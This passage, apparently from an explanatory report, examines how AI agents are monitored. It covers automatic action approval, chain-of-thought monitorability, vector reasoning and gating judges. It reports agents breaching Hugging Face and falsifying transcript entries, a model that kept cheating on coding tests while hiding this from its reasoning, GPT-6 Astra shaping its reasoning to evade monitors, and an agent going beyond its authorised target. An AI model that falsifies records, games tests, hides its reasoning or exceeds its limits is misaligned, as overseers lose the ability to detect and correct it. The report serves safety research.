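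Reconstructing events afterwards was also difficult. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over about five days, or nearly 600 an hour. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments and lacked timestamps for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues had to rely on AI agents to read them, and these agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time. About 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. All the falsified entries the researchers found were small tests, but the researchers couldn't rule out subtler ones. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the secrets the agents could read inside OpenAI also included credentials from the company's security monitoring tool.

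OpenAI has since extended its automatic monitoring of models' written reasoning and actions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. The pause rule may matter more than the faster notification. On 27 June, the responders had an alert and still let the test run, because they weren't required to stop it while they were unsure.

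OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the judgement after it knew what to look for. The agents had also been running without Auto-review. In preliminary checks, OpenAI found Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested.

### Should people still approve each action?

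If a person must approve each action, an agent can't do anything irreversible while it waits. Watching the agent gives no such guarantee, as the public post of the benchmark results showed. People who approve carefully also catch real mistakes. Employees had refused some of the 52 overeager actions in Anthropic's test set, and the classifier missed about nine of the 52. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems. Mitchell and colleagues, whom Anthropic cites, go further and argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, because risk rises with autonomy.

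Anthropic replies that few people review so carefully. Users approve nearly every prompt, and Anthropic reports that they now average 20 hours a week with Claude Code, so they have to spot a bad command among a great many good ones. People who tire of the prompts often switch them off or write broad standing permissions, which leaves them with less protection than an automatic approver would give. Anthropic therefore opposes laws that would require a person to approve every action. It thinks rules should focus on whether people can monitor the agent effectively and intervene when it matters.

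Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. The comparison also excludes sessions that weren't flagged. The experiment with planted commands is stronger evidence because the testers and the classifier judged the same commands. Both studies come from Anthropic, which benefits when its agents run for longer but also has reason to avoid accidents.

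The evidence supports replacing habitual click-through approval with an automatic approver, at least for ordinary coding, but it is much weaker for replacing approval with a person who watches and occasionally steps in. Anthropic's experiment compared a classifier with people who approved commands, and didn't include people who let the agent run and could interrupt it. The usage study shows that experienced users interrupt more often, but not that they interrupt before the dangerous commands. Adding a group of such users to the experiment would show whether they catch more than 13.6%.

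## What can be monitored when only one mode reasons in words?

The automatic approvers in Claude Code and Codex judge an action after the agent has chosen it. If the agent writes out its reasoning first, a monitor can catch a bad plan earlier. Suppose the coding agent can't repair the payments test and writes, "I could loosen the test so that it accepts the wrong total." A monitor that reads this can step in before the agent edits anything. The edit alone might look like ordinary work, because it changes only one number in a test file.

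Developers call this text a chain of thought. Usually only the slower, deliberate part of a system produces it. Helix's fast network outputs joint targets, and a practised coding agent may issue a routine command without comment. In both cases, a monitor that relies on this text has nothing to read.

### The case for watching the slow mode

An agent can pursue an aim in at least three ways, which differ in how much an outsider can see:

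- Habit: training rewarded an action in similar situations, so the agent repeats it. The agent needs no explicit goal that anyone could read.
- Lookahead: the agent predicts where several actions would lead and picks the one with the best score, as a chess program does. An overseer can inspect the predictions if the program exposes them.
- Explicit goals: the agent writes down a goal, divides it into subgoals and works through them. An overseer can read the goal and change it.

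Language-model agents that plan in text belong largely to the last group. If the written plan steers the fast part, overseers can concentrate on the plan, which is easier than making every learned habit safe. But the ability to plan also makes an agent more dangerous, because it can divide a harmful aim into steps, which might include stopping people from interfering.

Shane Legg of Google DeepMind has called this approach System 2 safety. Its proponents expect developers to build the necessary checks anyway, since an agent that reviews its plans also wastes less of its user's money. A full review would go like this:

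1. The agent pauses before a tool call, a new subgoal or a change to its memory.
2. The system estimates how much is at stake, so that trivial steps get little or no review.
3. A fresh copy of the model, which hasn't followed the reasoning so far, compares the proposal with rules that people have written.
4. It looks for likely harm, unwanted spending and conflicts with the agent's other goals. It also checks whether a new belief would change what those goals mean.
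5. It approves the proposal, sends it back or refers it to a person.

Claude Code's auto mode already reviews tool calls in a similar way. Reviewing subgoals and memory would catch problems sooner. For example, if the agent recorded that "temporary files" included anything without a backup, its instruction to delete only temporary files would become much more dangerous. A reviewer could catch that record before the agent deleted anything.

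The review doesn't depend entirely on honest reasoning, because the fresh copy can also judge the proposal by its likely consequences. But because the copy is the same model, it may share the agent's blind spots. It may also accept a bad argument, which is why Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from auto mode's classifier. A monitor should use the agent's written reasoning as evidence of what it intends, without treating it as a reason to approve.

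### Does the written reasoning drive the action?

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) sets out five conditions for monitoring a model's written reasoning. The model must need written reasoning for complex work, people must be able to read it, and it must reflect the computation behind the answer. A monitor must be able to catch harmful behaviour by reading it, and must do better than a monitor that sees only actions. If an early condition fails, meeting the later ones is of little use.

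The written reasoning can misrepresent the computation in several ways, and each needs its own test. For example, a model may settle on an answer and then write a justification. To detect this, researchers plant a cue that changes the answer and check whether the text mentions it. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) used hints as cues and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%.

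A model can copy a hinted answer without working anything out, so those discouraging figures may not apply to problems it has to reason through in words. Emmons and colleagues studied such problems, and the title of their paper summarizes the result: *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. An ordinary language model performs a fixed number of sequential steps for each word it writes, so if a problem needs more steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back.

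Even then, the words may not mean what they seem to. The model may need the extra steps but not the content of the sentences. To test for this, researchers alter the text and see whether performance falls, as it should if the model uses the content. The model may also hide information in its choice of words (steganography). Researchers test for this by rewording the text without changing its apparent meaning. If performance drops, the exact wording carried information that a reader would miss.

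Monitoring the reasoning can still help a lot in practice. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied a reasoning model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, for example by making the tests end early. A weaker model caught about 60% of the cheating when it saw only the actions, and about 95% when it also read the reasoning. Baker and colleagues then penalised the reasoning model for reasoning that the monitor flagged. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

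This limits how developers can use the review described above. If they train the agent to write text that passes the review, the behaviour may continue without showing up in the text. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety rules, lowers this risk in its reinforcement learning stage because the reward depends only on the final answer.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called such monitoring "a new and fragile opportunity". The position paper, written by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, argued for keeping reasoning readable so that monitors could use it.

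OpenAI followed with *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, 2025), which scores a monitor by multiplying the share of bad cases it catches by the share of good cases it clears, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. The researchers found little overall loss of monitorability during two large training runs. But on some tasks that needed less reasoning, such as science questions with a planted hint, the reasoning text became shorter and monitorability fell.

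Such a score also depends on the monitor. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites an experiment by Algaba and colleagues on predicting whether a model's answer was correct. How much it helped to see the reasoning depended substantially on how strong the reader was and whether it could see the original prompt. A score obtained with a strong monitor may therefore be too optimistic for a company that uses a cheaper, weaker one.

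### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI reported a substantial fall in monitorability for its new model, GPT-6 Astra. It tested the model in ordinary conditions and in adversarial ones, where the model had a reason to evade the monitor. According to the passages quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, Astra scored significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, even when the monitor had the full context, including the model's actions. So the fall isn't just a result of Astra writing less.

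Astra also has more control over what it writes. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol could shape its reasoning on request 16.1% of the time, and Astra 60.9%. The rise is a warning sign for monitoring, because a model needs this ability to hide a plan deliberately, although Forkast presents it as an improvement. In one test quoted by Gizmodo, telling Astra that a monitor was present could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately.

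OpenAI says, however, that the evasion findings come largely from tests that instructed Astra to evade monitoring. It has seen no sign of steganography, and thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Astra also behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol in a test that OpenAI based on the Hugging Face incident. When a task was difficult or impossible, Sol without its production safeguards went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra never did.

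That is a large improvement, but the fall in monitorability makes it harder to interpret. A model may stay within its limits because it respects them or because it recognises a test, and its reasoning is one of the few ways to tell which. OpenAI warned in a later note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability.

OpenAI also says the set of tasks that Astra can do without written reasoning is "greatly expanded". This bears on the argument from necessity, because a model that doesn't need to write out its reasoning can do a task without revealing it. Press reports attribute the change to a looped design, in which the model passes its internal state through the same layers several times before writing the next word. If one pass gives 60 sequential steps, four passes give 240, none of them in words. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI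 has not categorically confirmed the design.

Other companies report milder versions of the problem. Google DeepMind says Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than past models, but that its reasoning is still legible and informative. After adjusting for text length, the company found that the model has no more control over its own reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 has slightly more of this control than an earlier version. The companies use different tests, so nobody can rank their models from these reports.

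### Slow reasoning without words

A robot shows why designers might give up written reasoning altogether. If a cup is sliding towards the edge of a table, a description of its exact position takes longer to write than the robot has to catch it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LaST0*, built a controller whose slow part reasons in vectors instead. Like Fast-in-Slow, it combines both parts in one model:

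1. The slow part takes in the instruction and a camera image.
2. It predicts the next four key moments of the task. For each one it produces three vectors, which stand for the camera image, the 3D layout and the position of the robot.
3. The fast part uses these twelve vectors and the newest image to choose a movement at every step.
4. After four steps, the slow part makes new predictions.

Liu and colleagues trained the slow part on recordings in which they already knew what happened next. They used existing image and 3D models, and an encoder for the robot's position, to turn each later moment into target vectors, $z_t$. They then trained the slow part to make its predictions, $\hat z_t$, point in the same direction:

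$$\text{loss} = \sum_t \left(1 - \frac{\hat z_t \cdot z_t}{\|\hat z_t\|\,\|z_t\|}\right)$$

Each term is zero when the two vectors point the same way and one when they are at right angles.

On ten simulated tasks, the results were:

| Controller | Success | Decisions per second |
|---|---|---|
| LaST0 | 82% | 15.4 |
| LaST0 without the predicted vectors | 68% | not given |
| CoT-VLA | 66% | 1.1 |
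| π0.5 | 65% | 13.8 |

CoT-VLA, the comparison model with visible reasoning, predicts future images instead of writing sentences. A hand moving at half a metre per second would travel 45 centimetres between CoT-VLA's decisions and 3 centimetres between LaST0's. CoT-VLA did no better than a version of LaST0 that predicted no vectors, so visible reasoning improved neither speed nor accuracy here. With real robot arms, LaST0 succeeded in 72% of trials and CoT-VLA in 50%.

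This is only a partial loss for an overseer. OpenHelix's vector came to encode whatever helped the arm, and finding out what it held meant comparing it with words. LaST0's vectors have known targets, so an overseer could look up which stored images lie closest to a prediction. If the slow part predicted that the knife would end up beside someone's hand, the overseer might see this before the arm got there. The overseer could also use the formula above to measure the gap between prediction and outcome, and slow the robot down when the gap suddenly grew.

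Liu and colleagues didn't test either kind of monitor. Each vector compresses a whole image, so it may lose important detail. The predictions also give an expected outcome but not the reason behind it. The outcome may be enough to justify stopping a kitchen robot, but the reason matters more for an agent that negotiates contracts, and a prediction of the outcome wouldn't include it.

### When slow skills become fast habits

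Even a system that reasons in clear English can become less readable as it improves, because developers train its fast part to reproduce what the slow part has worked out. The design in *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) includes this step. When the slow part has repeatedly solved a type of problem, the fast part learns the solution, answers routine cases itself and passes the rest to the slow part.

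The method is older than language-model agents. In expert iteration, which Anthony, Tian and Barber introduced in 2017, a slow search looks many moves ahead in a board game and finds a better move than the fast network would have chosen. The network then learns to choose that move immediately. The improved network guides the next search, which finds even better moves. AlphaZero learned chess and Go in a similar way.

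A developer can collect a language model's successful runs, remove the reasoning, and train the model to go straight from the request to the result. *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024), a paper from Meta, reports that this worked for several methods of deliberate reasoning but not for step-by-step mathematics.

Suppose a coding agent makes 200 decisions in a run and writes out its reasoning for 120 of them. Training then turns the 90 most familiar of those 120 into habits, so the agent writes reasoning for only 30. If a monitor catches 90% of bad decisions with reasoning and 60% without, and bad decisions are spread evenly, its overall catch rate falls from 78% to 64.5% because it has less reasoning to read, even though the monitor itself is as good as before.

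In practice, bad decisions probably aren't spread evenly. The agent still reasons about unfamiliar problems, where mistakes may be more common, so the loss could be smaller than an even spread would suggest. But habits fail when a familiar situation has changed. An agent that has deleted hundreds of temporary folders might delete the sample invoices without writing any reasoning for a monitor to check.

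Nobody seems to have measured this effect directly. The expansion of what Astra can do without written reasoning and the shorter chains of thought during OpenAI's earlier training runs are both consistent with it. But neither result separates trained habits from changes in architecture, scale or other training. A direct test would give an agent the same decisions, with the same planted errors, before and after such training. It would count how many decisions still came with written reasoning and how many errors a fixed monitor caught.

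### A fast judge in front of a slow executor

So far the slow part has supplied the reasoning and the fast part the actions. Wang and colleagues reverse this. Their System-2 is a large, expensive model that does the work, while System-1 is a small one that decides which work is worth doing. SOMA also paired a fast monitor with a slow reasoner, but this judge examines every proposed action before the large model carries it out. It works in a loop:

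1. Predict: System-1 estimates how useful each proposed action would be.
2. Gate: it admits the actions whose estimated value clears a threshold.
3. Execute: System-2 carries them out.
4. Update: System-1 learns from the results.

For agents that use tools, the threshold can include the risk of permanent harm. System-1 admits action $i$ if

$$\hat u(i) - \left[\lambda^{\mathsf T} c(i) + \lambda_{\text{risk}}\Pr(\text{irrecoverable}\mid i)\right] \ge V_{\varnothing}$$

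Here $\hat u(i)$ is the estimated benefit, $c(i)$ lists the time, money and tokens the action would use, $\lambda$ sets how much weight each of these gets, and $V_{\varnothing}$ is the value of holding back. Suppose that deleting a folder would save the agent three minutes and that holding back has a value of zero. If there is a 1% chance that the folder holds the only copy of something, and the user counts that loss as equal to 600 minutes, the expected harm is six minutes. This exceeds the three minutes saved, so System-1 doesn't delete the folder. Wang and colleagues add that some harms shouldn't be traded against money or time at all and need a separate limit.

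The paper calls System-1 "a natural place for oversight" because it receives every proposal before a capable system acts. The paper doesn't test this argument, which rests on System-1's position in the loop. Its evidence comes from studies of choosing training examples, many by the same researchers, in which predicting which examples would be useful saved computation. It acknowledges that nobody has measured whether the conditions for similar savings hold once a system is in use.

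Unlike a reviewer reading finished work, the judge learns only from the actions it admits. If it wrongly rejects a type of action, System-2 never performs that action, so the judge never sees a result that could correct the mistake. Wang and colleagues therefore have System-2 carry out a random sample of rejected actions. The sampling rate must not depend on System-1's scores, because the sample is used to audit those scores.

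Suppose System-1 rejects 800 of 1,000 proposals and System-2 carries out 5% of the rejected ones, which is 40. If two of them turn out to be useful, each stands for 20 others, so System-1 probably rejected about 40 useful actions. The audit is affordable. With a perfect judge, the cost as a share of carrying out everything is

$$\rho_u + r + a(1-\rho_u)$$

where $\rho_u$ is the share of useful actions, $r$ is the relative cost of judging one and $a$ is the audit rate. If 20% are useful and judging costs 1% as much as acting, the system spends 21% of the full cost without the audit and 25% with it.

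This audit doesn't transfer directly to safety. If a judge blocks the deletion of a live database, the overseer can't safely test that decision by carrying out the deletion. It would have to replay the action in a sandbox or ask a person to inspect it. The judge's worst mistakes are the harmful actions it approves. Those actions are carried out, but harm such as a leaked password may not show up in the outcome of the task, so the overseer should audit a sample of approvals too.

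Wang and colleagues suggest adding a bonus for uncertainty to the judge's score, to find useful actions the judge might have underrated. This lets more doubtful actions through, whereas a safety check should lower the score when the judge is unsure. A single score can't do both, so a system that uses this loop for oversight needs a separate safety test with its own threshold.

The judge's decisions may be hard to interpret, since it returns only a score. Giving it access to System-2's internal features makes it more accurate but also gives it System-2's blind spots. For oversight, encoding each proposal independently of System-2 is probably worth some loss of accuracy. The judge also needs to score actions in groups, because a dozen clicks that look pointless individually may together reach a payment page.

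### What to watch in each part

No single signal covers both modes, so the choice depends on where the system makes its decisions and what it leaves behind:

| Where to look | What to monitor | What it can reveal | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow mode that writes | Plans, new subgoals and changes to memory | A bad intention before any action | When the text leaves out what drove the choice |
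| Slow mode that uses vectors | Predicted outcomes, and their gap from what happens | What the system expects to bring about | When the reason matters more than the outcome |
| Channel between the modes | Whether behaviour changes when someone freezes or alters the message | Whether the slow mode steers the fast one | It can't clear an individual run |
| Fast mode | Actions and their effects, singly and across the run | Harm, whatever caused it | When the first harmful action is irreversible |
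| Fast judge | Samples of both approvals and refusals | Blind spots in its scores | When a test of a refused action would be dangerous |

Every system should include action monitoring, because it works whether the decision came from a written plan, a vector or a habit. Before anyone relies on reading plans, they should test whether altering the slow mode's message changes what the fast mode does. If it doesn't, reading the plan more closely won't make the system safer.

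When a model neither writes its reasoning nor has vectors with known targets, the remaining option is to monitor its internal states. The detector that outperformed SOMA on some measures did this, but outsiders rarely have the access it needs. Developers also often keep the raw text of written reasoning private so that competitors can't train on it. Davies and Bearman recommend giving qualified evaluators that text, along with enough detail about the architecture to check whether the model needs to write out its reasoning at all.

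They also propose measuring how much the written reasoning helps, by comparing monitors that see only the actions, only the reasoning, or everything. In Baker and colleagues' experiment, the reasoning added about 35 percentage points. A developer should repeat the comparison for every new model and, if the gap closes, shift its monitoring effort towards actions and internal states. It should also find out whether the gap closed because action monitoring improved, which would be good, or because the model stopped writing down anything useful.
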